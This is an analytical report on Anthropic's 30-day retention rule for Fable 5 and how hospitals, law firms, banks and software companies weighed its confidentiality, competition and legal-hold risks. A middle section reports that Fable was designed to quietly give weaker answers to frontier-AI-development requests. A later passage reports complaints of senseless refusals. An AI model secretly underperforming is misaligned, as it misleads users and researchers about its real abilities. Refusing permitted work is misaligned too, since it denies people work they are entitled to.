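The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital or insurer use an outside supplier to handle patient data if the supplier signs a business associate agreement (BAA). Anthropic signs these agreements without requiring zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, a customer with its "HIPAA-ready" API can send patient data to Fable 5 under standard retention. This is a good answer to the claim that health law itself forbids 30-day storage.

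A developer who changes one setting to use Fable 5 could unknowingly put patient data outside Anthropic's agreement. The agreement covers Claude Code with ZDR, but Claude Code normally cannot use Fable 5 with ZDR on. If the hospital switches to standard retention, its developers can use Fable 5, but the agreement no longer covers Claude Code unless the hospital is on a suitable Enterprise plan and applies a special configuration. The agreement also does not cover Claude Code on the HIPAA-ready API.

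Bedrock customers had a worse problem over the summer. InfoQ quoted a user who had a business associate agreement (BAA) with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic for the same service. Anthropic's BAA excludes anything bought through another company's cloud. Unless AWS and Anthropic had a suitable agreement with each other, a hospital probably had no lawful way to send patient data to Fable 5 on Bedrock while the transfer clause was in force. Since September, AWS has kept and reviewed the data itself, so a hospital's existing BAA with AWS may be enough.

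#### Lawyers and banks

Lutkus, an attorney, based the warning to lawyers on their duties to protect clients' confidential information and, under Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, to understand the risks of the technology they use. A lawyer who uses Fable 5 on privileged work therefore has to know that someone is storing it. But neither duty prohibits storage by a supplier. The confidentiality rule requires reasonable precautions, and law firms keep email and client files with cloud companies for years.

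Privilege protects communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. A client can lose it by sharing them with outsiders, but using a supplier that has promised confidentiality does not usually forfeit it. The risk seems greater if an Anthropic employee reads a flagged file, because the employee is looking for misuse, not helping the lawyer. Anthropic replies that only a small set of approved reviewers can read flagged files and that it logs every access. Lutkus accepts that these measures offer protection but does not consider them equivalent to zero retention. For especially sensitive cases, a firm would be sensible to ask the client first or use an older model.

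The most confident claims were about banks. In Hacker News' *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, a discussion among software practitioners, one commenter wrote that many of Anthropic's largest clients "literally cannot allow this without regulator sign-off". That is probably too strong, because US and EU rules generally let banks share customers' non-public information with a supplier if they check the supplier and restrict what it does with the data. Regulators examine how a bank manages its suppliers but do not normally approve each one. Banks can show some material, such as confidential reports by bank examiners, to outsiders only in limited circumstances. An AI office agent with access to the compliance department's files could send one of these reports by accident.

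Another commenter replied that nobody asks a central bank to approve the records a phone company keeps of a bank's calls. The comparison is poor because call records show who called whom, while stored prompts contain what people wrote. A third commenter expected the largest customers to negotiate their own terms. Anthropic took a step in that direction in September when it offered zero data retention to eligible customers.

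#### Promises to customers

The confidentiality objection is strongest when it rests on ordinary contracts. A business that sells software or services often promises its customers that only named suppliers will hold their data, or that no AI provider will store it. If the promise is clear, the company cannot use Fable 5 on that data under the 30-day rule without the customer's agreement, however careful Anthropic is. One of the Hacker News commenters made this point about Bedrock, arguing that it most benefited companies whose contracts limited who could receive data.

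One client's objection can lead a company to give up Fable 5 for all its clients. Suppose a payroll company has 200 clients, each with a right to object to new suppliers, and three of them object to Anthropic. The company has to keep those three clients' records away from Fable 5, lose the clients, or give up the model. If its agents search a single database that holds all 200 clients' records, giving up the model may be the easiest choice.

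A company can also break its promise of confidentiality because of a supplier's decision. Forrester warned that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. It advised companies to require suppliers to disclose which models they use and to tighten contract terms on data storage. This is good advice, but following it across hundreds of suppliers takes months, and the rule took effect the day Anthropic announced it.

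Anthropic's first answer was to offer separate workspaces, which let a company keep its promise but require it to use an older model for the restricted work. Anthropic later accepted that this was not enough for everyone. In the November version of its page on Covered Models, it offers EFS to organisations whose "privacy or regulatory obligations make Anthropic-held data retention difficult". On Bedrock, AWS gives EFS-eligible customers zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, it will store their traffic for up to 30 days too, and it plans to let them supply the storage and the encryption keys.

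## The competition objection: a supplier that also competes with its customers

Even a company with no confidentiality obligations may want to keep its prompts from Anthropic. Anthropic sells finished software as well as access to its models, and some of that software competes with its customers' products. Under the 30-day rule, some customers would therefore be leaving a month of their work with a possible competitor.

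### The Wall Street Journal's article

The Wall Street Journal brought this worry to a wide audience in late July. Its article, which Hindustan Times republished on 29 July as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026), was about growing distrust of Anthropic among startup founders and researchers. The summary under the headline lists their grievances as competitive tactics, guardrails and the company's lack of support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but does not mention data retention.

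The article itself covered the rule briefly. 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), a long summary from the technology desk of a Chinese news site, deals with it mainly in three short paragraphs at the end. Some companies were unhappy about losing zero data retention (ZDR), especially those in industries with sensitive data. Some also feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data, which would help it launch competing products. The summary names none of these companies.

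The people the article does name were talking about other things. Dylan Field, chief executive of the design-software company Figma, and Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, commented on a product launch. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get regulation in its favour. Mark Suman, who runs the startup Maple, found it odd that Anthropic opposes distillation after training on the whole internet without paying royalties. The article also reported that Anthropic was one of the few well-known AI companies not to sign an open letter in support of open-weight models. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended Anthropic only on the dangers of releasing powerful models openly.

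The article is therefore decent evidence that some people in the industry distrusted Anthropic, but weak evidence of how many customers objected to the 30-day rule or how strongly.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Journal that staff could not view any retained conversation, that the company had promised not to train new models on the data, and that the rule covered only its most capable models. The statement about staff, at least as 凤凰网科技 reports it, is too strong, because Anthropic's policy lets approved reviewers read flagged conversations. The spokesperson could have answered the competition objection better by citing Anthropic's June promise to use the data only for safety, which would rule out using it to plan products as well as to train models.

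### Claude Design and Figma

The distrust began in April, before the rule became public. On the 17th, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Design to its paying subscribers. A user types a description of a visual or uploads a sketch, and Claude produces the design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Design to speed up graphic design projects* (2026). The tool also makes prototypes, which is close to Figma's main business, software for designing apps and websites.

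Figma had partnered with Anthropic on AI-assisted tools. Rieger, writing in the technology publication BetaKit, says the launch reportedly blindsided Figma. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026) quotes Field as telling the audience at an event soon afterwards that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid in their communications". Sachs, who was at the same event, thought that some companies "might have been overly trusting".

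Several founders concluded that Anthropic might compete for their customers next. Ashish Nagar, chief executive of LevelAI, told Techstrong.ai for *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition* that model providers are "competitors, not utilities". Unlike an electricity company, an AI company can notice that an industry uses its service heavily and enter that industry itself, because the model it rents out often performs many of the functions of its customers' products.

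The fear extended beyond software companies. In May, City AM's opinion piece *Claude was the nice guy of AI* described a meeting with the technology chief of a large financial institution who was terrified that Claude would "devour all of us". This shows that the fear existed before the rule, though one anonymous executive in an opinion piece is too little evidence to judge how common it was.

Some of this fear is unrelated to the data that customers send to Anthropic. Bratton reports in *Figma and HubSpot CEOs Say They Aren't Fazed by Risks* that software companies' securities filings have begun to warn of competition from AI agents. The risk is that a software company's own customers will use agents to copy its apps or extract data from them, which could happen even if the company had never sent Anthropic a prompt.

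### The hidden limits in Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 in June deepened the distrust because of the 30-day rule and a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic sets out its safety information about a model. Readers found the paragraph within hours.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable was designed to give weaker answers than it could when it detected a request about cutting-edge AI development. Such requests included help with building the infrastructure used to train large models. Users saw a notice when Fable diverted a cybersecurity or biology request, but not when it weakened an answer about AI development. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

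That is a small share, but the secrecy also affects people outside it. A developer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or was held back. Researchers who test Fable's abilities have the same problem when it scores poorly.

Many critics saw the limits as a way to hold back competitors. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect took Anthropic to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side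 with Anthropic.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reports that Anthropic meant to keep out Chinese AI labs, although the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers. The spokesperson later gave the Journal much the same reason, saying that the limits were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using the models in ways that create serious security risks. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't explain why the limits had to be secret. Anthropic's defence in the system card was that enforcing them through safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Presumably a lab that doesn't know it is getting weaker answers is slower to look for a way round the limits.

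Anthropic apologized the next day and made the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The limits stayed in place, however, and Fable continued to refuse requests that its classifiers flagged. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about competition, because Anthropic could still use its best model for work that it restricted for everyone else.

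Critics could cite the episode as a reason to doubt what Anthropic says about stored prompts, but it only partly supports that doubt. Anthropic had published the policy itself, though where few customers would look, and none of the critics pointed to a broken promise. But the company had been willing to give paying customers worse answers without telling them at the time, and on the same day it asked some of them to trust it with their text.

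### Nadella's warning

On 12 July Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, generalized the worry in an essay on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes at length. Nadella began with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Nadella argued that AI shifts the risk from the seller to the buyer, because a company has to reveal its own know-how to get good work out of a model and so gives up knowledge as well as money.

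Nadella uses "exhaust" for the material that leaks, which includes the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, above all, the corrections people make when the model is wrong. Suppose an insurer's staff use Claude to assess claims. Claude recommends paying for a burst pipe, and an experienced assessor overrules it because the photographs show old rust. That correction is of little use by itself, but a month of corrections from 200 assessors would come close to a manual of how the insurer decides claims, which the insurer may never have written down.

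The essay describes well what prompts can contain, and it goes further than the usual concern about personal data, but it is less convincing about what AI companies do with them. PPC Land points out that it cites no research measuring the transfer and proposes no way to measure it. Nadella also complains that model providers reserve the right to learn from customers' usage, but Anthropic's terms forbid training new models on the data it keeps under the 30-day rule. The terms for some other services have exceptions. For the link between Claude and HubSpot's customer-records software, Anthropic does not train on the data unless customers, for example, give feedback or opt in. An insurer worried about its assessors' corrections should check what happens when an assessor sends feedback on an answer.

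Microsoft has a large interest in the argument. Nadella recommends that companies keep their learning inside private cloud environments and use a software layer that lets them switch between AI providers. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, observes that Microsoft sells both and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, has extensive access to a company's email, files and chats. In a 2024 survey cited in The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*, roughly half of the data chiefs had paused or restricted Copilot over similar fears.

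*Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Nadella also complained to Microsoft engineers that Fable refused requests in ways that made no sense for a creation tool. By October, Microsoft was trying to rely less on other companies' AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026).

Other prominent critics had similar interests. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, said that business clients were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers, and his company published a manifesto that called data retention "your treasure". Palantir sells a platform that it says lets companies use any model without exposing their know-how. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned clients of OpenAI and Anthropic that they were letting the fox into the henhouse, and David Sacks, an investor and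 former White House AI adviser, backed Karp on a podcast. Rieger notes that all three have interests in Anthropic's competitors. They had reason to make these arguments whether or not any customer's know-how had leaked. They may be right, but their warnings add little evidence of a leak.

### Training, product research and bargaining power

The critics treated three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that Anthropic trains its models on stored prompts. In the insurer's case, this would give rival insurers a Claude that knows about old rust. The second is that Anthropic studies the prompts to decide what to build, and might then sell its own product for handling insurance claims. The third is that Anthropic gains bargaining power, and could raise the insurer's price once the insurer can no longer manage without Claude.

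#### Training on the data

None of the critics gave an example of Anthropic training on a business customer's stored prompts, and Anthropic has promised not to. But the lack of examples is weaker evidence than usual, because outsiders could hardly detect such training. If Claude got better at judging burst pipes, for example, they would struggle to tell whether it had learned from a customer's prompts or from a textbook.

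The rule also gave Anthropic less new opportunity to misuse customer data than the critics implied. Anthropic already stored ordinary API customers' prompts, so if it were willing to break its promise not to train on business data, it had plenty to use before June. The rule did add data from customers who had taken more care to protect it, and some of that data was probably more valuable.

The promise covers new Claude models but may not cover misuse classifiers, which Anthropic probably trains or tests on some of the stored data to reduce false alarms. This should matter little to a customer worried about competition, because a rival insurer could not learn how to assess a claim from a classifier that scores prompts for signs of an attack.

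#### Learning what to build

Figma is the main case behind this fear, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic uses stored data to compete with its customers. Anthropic launched Claude Design almost eight weeks before the rule took effect. Field complained about what Anthropic had told people, and neither Field nor Sachs is reported as accusing it of studying Figma's prompts. Anthropic had no need to study them, because anyone can open Figma and see what it does, and partners usually learn something of each other's plans.

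A supplier can also learn which markets are promising from its own bills. If law-software companies triple their spending on Claude in a year, Anthropic knows that legal work is a promising market without reading anything they wrote. Anthropic could see this spending even under ZDR, because it has to count a customer's usage to charge for it.

Stored text would add detail about how a product works. Many AI startups send Claude long instructions with every request, explaining how to do the task, which mistakes to avoid and what a good answer looks like. In some cases those instructions are most of the product, and a rival that had them could save months of trial and error. Such a startup has good reason to be careful, even though nobody has shown that Anthropic misused a customer's text. A hospital or a steelmaker has much less to fear from Anthropic as a competitor.

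Anthropic's promise to use the data only for safety directly answers these startups, but how much it protects them depends on what the company counts as safety. Anthropic treated the hidden limits as a safeguard, but they also restricted companies that were trying to build competing models. It similarly presents distillation as a security problem, though distillation also threatens its sales. A customer that develops its own models could therefore find Anthropic looking into its research for a reason that Anthropic sincerely regards as safety. Safety and competition are easier to separate for most other customers. An improvement in an insurer's software for assessing claims, for example, would not be a safety matter.

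#### Bargaining power

There is better evidence that Anthropic has power over its customers. Rieger puts its share of the enterprise market at 41%. Tim Leehealey of the software company Strike48 told Techstrong.ai that after his firm standardised on particular Claude models, Anthropic raised their prices and discontinued them. The firm says this cost it "30K a day" for a time. Tom Siebel, who runs the business-software company C3.ai, said Anthropic had unlimited pricing power, which he considered close to abusive but not unethical. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly that leaves businesses with too little leverage.

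The way Anthropic introduced the rule also suggests that it had power over its customers, since a supplier with several equally good rivals would have found it hard to make customers give up a negotiated guarantee without notice. That power was not complete, though. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the AI-development limits secret, and in less than three months it was offering some customers a way to use Fable without the 30-day storage.

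But stored prompts probably contribute little to this power. Nadella describes knowledge that builds up with the supplier over years, whereas Anthropic deletes most of the text after 30 days, so little accumulates unless it trains on the text or studies it before then. Storage doesn't make it harder to leave either, since a customer can keep its own copy of everything it sends. Companies are tied to Claude because they have written instructions and tests to suit one model, their staff have got used to it, and they lack an equally good replacement.

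A useful test from Nadella's essay is whether a company could carry on with other models if it lost the one it uses. Fable customers faced this situation in June, when the government's order made the model unavailable for more than two weeks. Nagar advised building systems in which any model can be replaced. A company that has done this can bargain with Anthropic over both price and retention, while one that hasn't would be nearly as dependent on Anthropic even if it had ZDR.

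## How far the promises on deletion, access and training can be relied on

Most objections to the 30-day rule would matter less if customers could be sure what Anthropic does with the stored text. The company promises to delete it after 30 days, to restrict which staff can read it, and not to train new Claude models on it. Customers can enforce some of these promises through contracts and technical controls, but for the rest they depend on outside checks or on Anthropic's wish to protect its reputation. Even if Anthropic is honest, it could break a promise by mistake. An automatic deletion system could fail unnoticed, as the biological-weapons classifiers did when Anthropic left them off for contractors' traffic.

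### What "almost all cases" leaves out

In June Anthropic promised "deletion after 30 days in almost all cases". The exceptions, which are safety investigations and legal duties, cover more than that phrase suggests, but Anthropic names them and sets a time limit for flagged material. A commenter in a Hacker News thread, lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, was therefore too pessimistic in taking "almost" to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wanted.

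Under Anthropic's retention policy for business customers, the two-year limit applies to any chat that Anthropic's classifiers flag "as violating our Usage Policy", even under ZDR. Customers have some control over two other exceptions. When someone at a company rates an answer or reports a bug, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. If the contract permits it, Anthropic may also anonymise a company's data for research or statistics and keep it longer.

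Anthropic has also broadened its description of the safety exception. Its June help page exempted data from deletion if it was "part of a safety investigation", but a later version exempts data that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. An investigation suggests that a person has read the text and found a reason to keep it, whereas a flag may need only a high score from a classifier, and many flags are false alarms. The November page on Covered Models still mentions only investigations. A careful customer should assume that the broader version applies, since Anthropic's general terms already let it keep flagged sessions.

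Anthropic calls these cases rare but does not give a rate. The closest published figure is for diversions to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. If every diversion counted as a flag, Anthropic could keep up to 1 session in 20 for two years, which would not be rare. It probably doesn't count them all, because the classifiers also stop many questions that break no rule. Customers would have to ask Anthropic how much of their text it keeps beyond 30 days.

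A customer cannot watch Anthropic delete its data, and if the deletion failed, the customer would probably find out only from Anthropic or after a breach. Automatic deletion is still more dependable than asking staff to delete files, and the customer can hold Anthropic to whatever its contract requires.

### When a court orders a company to keep records

A legal hold is a duty, often under a court order, to keep records that a company would otherwise delete. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in California placed Anthropic under a hold covering more than 500 million prompts and outputs, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (30 July 2026). Half are a random selection from before 28 January 2026, and the other 250 million come from between that date and 24 March. Anthropic must also keep records from the period that contain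 certain terms relevant to the case.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) describes three related lawsuits in which music companies accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright by training its models on song lyrics. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reported that the publishers filed the second suit on 28 January. That filing probably explains the dividing date.

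The figure of 500 million is so large partly because few people ask Claude for lyrics. If 1 exchange in 10,000 involves them, a random selection of that size contains about 50,000 relevant exchanges and more than 499 million irrelevant ones. In the first lawsuit, according to the legal research service Midpage, the court ordered a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs after Anthropic argued that this was too onerous. As Mealey's reports it, the July order requires Anthropic only to keep the records, which is a lighter duty than handing them over.

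None of these records can come from Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic released eleven weeks after the last date in the order. Mealey's does not report whether the records include business customers' data. They may well include some business chats, because Anthropic keeps Enterprise chats until the customer deletes them. API traffic is less likely to be included, because under the standard terms Anthropic would have deleted March's prompts by late April unless it had already set some aside for the lawsuits. Ordinary ZDR traffic should not be included because Anthropic never stored it, but flagged ZDR sessions could be.

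OpenAI received a more disruptive order a year earlier, in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times. On 13 May 2025 the court told OpenAI to preserve and separate output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The order covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a legal right to have erased. Within days the court refused to reconsider or narrow it. By October 2025 the court had approved a negotiated change that ended the duty to keep new data, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

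The order against Anthropic covers old records from a fixed period, while the one against OpenAI covered new data as it arrived. This difference matters more than the 500 million figure, because an order like the one against OpenAI would suspend Anthropic's 30-day deletion, perhaps for months, and the text kept during that time could stay in storage for years. Fable customers could do little to stop this, because they would not be parties to the case and Anthropic's terms make an exception for legal duties. With ZDR there would normally be no stored text to preserve, although a court might conceivably order a provider to start storing it.

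These holds can last a long time. When the court rescheduled the lyrics cases in April, it left the first case's trial date open. In November a judge dismissed claims concerning more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Courts put some limits on what the other side in a lawsuit can see. *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a judge refused to give the publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics, because she was not persuaded that the case required them. This would be less reassuring to a business whose prompts contain names.

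### Who can read the stored text

On its June help page, Anthropic said that only a small set of approved reviewers could read customers' conversations. It said their software prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text, and that a tamper-proof log recorded every access.

Anthropic overstated the restriction when it told the Wall Street Journal that staff could not view any retained conversation. Its later help page makes a similar claim with an important qualification: "By default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations." Reviewers can still read them through what Anthropic calls a controlled access path.

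The later page is also vaguer about what can lead to a review. In June, it had to be a flag for "potential serious harm". Now "potential harm" is enough, and a flag is given only as an example. The page no longer includes the ban on exporting text, though it still lists the approved reviewers and the tamper-proof log. Companies often shorten help pages, so Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do. But a customer that accepted the rule in June because of the export ban should check that its contract includes one.

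Both versions refer customers to a technical white paper in Anthropic's Trust Center for the privacy controls and the threat model (the kinds of attack the controls are meant to resist). A security team can use such a paper to judge whether the design is sensible, but only an independent test could show that the system works as Anthropic describes. Anthropic promises regular testing of its security programme on the help page but does not say who does it.

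#### The access log

Some customers can get a record of each time an Anthropic employee views their text. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that each entry gives the time, the department, a reason and the identifier of the message, but not the employee's name. A law firm that stores these identifiers with its own records can work out which client's document the employee opened and tell that client. An entry may take two business days to arrive, so the firm will usually learn of the access too late to object.

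In the autumn Anthropic was also testing a signed version of the log, to which it can add entries but from which it cannot secretly remove them. If Anthropic altered or deleted an old entry, the log's new mathematical fingerprint would no longer be consistent with the one the customer had saved. This is a real technical control, and the customer can run the check on its own computers. But the check cannot detect a viewing that Anthropic never recorded, so the customer still depends on Anthropic's assurance that every internal tool able to reach the text records each view.

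Anthropic offers the log only to customers it considers eligible, and not on Bedrock or Foundry or for the Claude models that Google manages. It also does not offer the log to platforms that serve Claude to their own users. That excludes many software companies, which have often made the strictest promises about who sees their customers' data. The log records only access by people. Anthropic's classifiers process all the text without creating an entry, so an empty log shows only that no employee has looked at the text.

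#### Keys that the customer holds

Customer-managed encryption keys give a customer more control than the log does. The customer creates a key in its own cloud account, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt the stored text. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. A customer that hears of a break-in at Anthropic could make most of its stored text unreadable without waiting for Anthropic to delete it. Apart from keeping the data in its own storage under EFS, this is the closest a customer can get to enforcing deletion itself.

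The key protects less while it is switched on, because Anthropic's systems have to decrypt the text to scan it for misuse, and an intruder who controlled those systems could probably read it too. Anthropic warned in the June version of *Customer-managed encryption keys* that disabling the key would make everything it protects in that workspace permanently inaccessible. At that time the keys worked only in US regions and were unavailable to customers with HIPAA-enabled accounts, which ruled out many hospitals and some European companies. A company also cannot use a key and ZDR in the same workspace, because Anthropic requires workspaces with keys to retain data.

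The key also does not cover text that Anthropic preserves for an investigation. Anthropic encrypts that text again outside the customer's key, so the investigation can continue even if the customer withdraws the key. In June, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* told customers that this happened only after a person had reviewed the text. By November, Anthropic allowed an automated safety system to start the process, although it said that preservation ordinarily follows human review. The customer still gets a notice in its log, but the notice may arrive after the customer has lost control of the text.

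### Training as a contract term

Anthropic's promise not to train on business data is its broadest and the hardest to check. Anthropic states in its API documentation that "retained data is never used for model training without your express permission." The documentation contained the same sentence just before the June rule, so the rule did not weaken the promise.

The sentence may also protect customers better than the launch promise about new Claude models. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to get a customer's permission before training even a misuse classifier on that customer's retained text. Customers who care about the difference can ask Anthropic to confirm in writing whether this reading is correct.

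A customer is better off with an important promise in its signed agreement than in documentation, which a company can usually rewrite without the customer's signature. Breaking a promise in the agreement would be a breach of contract, but the customer would still need evidence, and it could hardly get that by studying Claude's answers. It might get some during a lawsuit, since the publishers in the lyrics case have obtained a good deal of Anthropic's internal material through the courts, but most customers would never have enough suspicion to sue.

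Anthropic's promises on training can change, as its promise to consumers did. Until August 2025 the company promised consumers that it would not train on their chats, according to a blog post by Char. It then introduced a setting that allowed training and gave users until 28 September to choose. Those who allowed it also accepted the five-year storage. If users refused, Anthropic would keep their chats for only 30 days and not train on them. Char reports that critics called the change a "privacy pivot".

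Char describes the training setting as opt-in, but ConductAtlas says the consumer privacy policy that took effect in January 2026 authorises training unless the user opts out. The difference matters for people who never change their settings, and ConductAtlas's account is the better guide to what the policy now permits. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic may train on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out. The sentence in the business documentation has no such exception.

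Business customers are better protected than consumers were in 2025, because a negotiated contract usually fixes the terms for a period and Anthropic cannot replace it by asking users to accept a new policy. But Anthropic could make training on customer data a condition of using its best model, as it did with 30-day storage. It has given no sign that it intends to, and it would probably lose many business customers if it did. A company that wants to rule this out can ask for a training ban that covers future models as well as current ones.

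### What an intruder or a court could reach

Someone who breaks into a provider's storage can take only the data stored there, and a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) normally covers only records that already exist. The table compares the data Anthropic would hold for a customer that buys directly from it.

| Material | With ZDR | With 30-day storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and outputs | Only requests in progress | At least the last 30 days |
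| Flagged sessions | Up to two years | Up to two years |
| Classifier results | Kept, for up to seven years if a chat is flagged | Kept, for up to seven years if a chat is flagged |
| Uploaded files | Kept until the customer deletes them or they expire | Kept until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| New text during an order like OpenAI's | Normally none, apart from flagged sessions | Everything, for as long as the order requires |

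The rule's effect depends on how often Anthropic flags text. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a day, and Anthropic flags 1% of them and keeps those for the full two years. With ZDR, Anthropic eventually holds 73,000 flagged requests. With 30-day storage, it holds about 370,000 requests, five times as many. If it flags only 0.1%, the figures are 7,300 and about 307,000, or about 42 times as many. Companies whose work rarely sets off a classifier, such as law firms that handle ordinary contracts, therefore lose the most. A firm that tests computer security may already have had a lot of text in storage under ZDR.

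Zero data retention (ZDR) would also give little protection against an intruder who can read requests as they arrive. If the intruder stayed for a week, a ZDR customer would have a week of traffic exposed, and a customer with 30-day storage about 37 days. If a thief instead copied a database and left, ZDR would protect almost everything except flagged sessions and stored files. Anthropic promises to notify customers of a breach in accordance with their agreements. That may be enough for stolen passwords, which the customer can change, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record.

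Anthropic's data retention adds less risk from subpoenas than from breaches, because a business usually has its own copies of what it sent to Claude. Someone who sues the business will generally request the documents from it directly, and its lawyers can object. Anthropic's copies matter more when the business has deleted its own, or when an investigator goes to Anthropic without telling the business.

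Companies that give up ZDR can also end up with much more than 30 days of stored text if they don't check their other settings. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's compliance staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. According to the November documentation, it stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' own machines for six years unless the company has set a shorter period. It does not capture those sessions while ZDR is in effect. A company that turns off ZDR so that its programmers can use Fable 5 could therefore start building up six years of transcripts. These records are for the customer's own use, but an intruder or a court could also obtain them.

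AWS itself now stores and reviews Bedrock customers' text, so a subpoena to Anthropic should yield little of their recent text. AWS still keeps a month of their prompts, and customers have to judge its promises about that data instead of Anthropic's.

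## What companies did: refuse, divide their work, accept or switch

Since customers could not fully check Anthropic's promises, each company had to decide whether Fable 5 was worth the risk. A company with zero data retention (ZDR) could refuse Fable 5 and stay on older models, turn on storage for part of its work, accept the rule for all of it, or move work to another provider or to an open-weight model on its own computers. Few organisations said publicly between June and August which option they had chosen.

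### Refusing Fable 5

The best-known refusal was Microsoft's. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Warren (2026) reported in the Verge article *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* that Microsoft employees could not select Fable 5 in their internal versions of GitHub Copilot, the company's programming assistant. They could still use every other Claude model there because those ran under ZDR. Microsoft had told staff that its lawyers were evaluating the new retention terms, mainly out of concern for customer data and confidential information. It was unclear whether they would approve the model.

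Other outlets made the restriction sound more final than Warren's report did. FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* mentions in passing that Microsoft "blocked its employees from using Fable 5", and Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* calls it a ban in the title. Warren's report describes only one tool and a legal review that was still unfinished. It relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft did not comment in time. Two days later Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone, so the restriction had little time to matter.

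Microsoft was meanwhile selling Fable to its own customers through Copilot and Foundry. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a customer that turns on Fable agrees to the storage of its own data, whereas Microsoft's engineers often work with data from other companies that had not agreed to its storage.

The University of Texas at Dallas kept Fable off in its Claude service even after Anthropic brought the model back in July. UT Dallas' *Claude for Education FAQs* explains that Fable "does not yet line up with" the university's obligations on data governance and research protection. The AI-hardware entrepreneur Naveen Rao said that his team could not use Fable because the team's prompts contain its designs. His reason differs from the university's because a company may want to protect its own designs even when no law or contract requires it.

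Others predicted refusals without naming anyone who had refused. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* expected the terms to be "a giant no on client work" at law firms. A German Reddit user quoted by InfoQ called the terms a deal breaker and guessed that many German and European companies would agree. These are reasonable guesses by people who know their industries, but law firms and banks seem to have made their decisions in private.

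Two banks cut off some employees' access to Claude in 2026, but apparently not because of the retention rule. Goldman Sachs had ended its Hong Kong staff's access by April, two months before the rule existed. According to FStech, the bank had taken a strict view of Anthropic's terms, which ban use of its models in Greater China. JPMorgan's later block also covered Hong Kong staff, so it probably had the same cause.

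A company that refuses Fable and uses Opus 4.8 instead gives up some performance, and the amount varies widely with the work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, tests models on complete legal tasks and passes an answer only if it meets every requirement. Harvey (2026) reported on launch day that Fable passed 13.3% of these tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 10.4%. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, tested the models on its own private code. Anthropic's *Securing the frontier* (2026), an interview with a JetBrains technology chief, reports that Fable passed 44.3% of the Python tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 28.2%.

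On those figures, a law firm that refuses Fable succeeds at about 29 fewer of every 1,000 difficult tasks, and a software company at about 161 fewer. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, and a legal draft that fails Harvey's strict standard may still save a lawyer time. The companies that reported these results also had commercial reasons to present Fable favourably. Still, the figures suggest that law firms, which have some of the strictest duties of confidentiality, may have had less to gain from the new model.

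### Dividing the work

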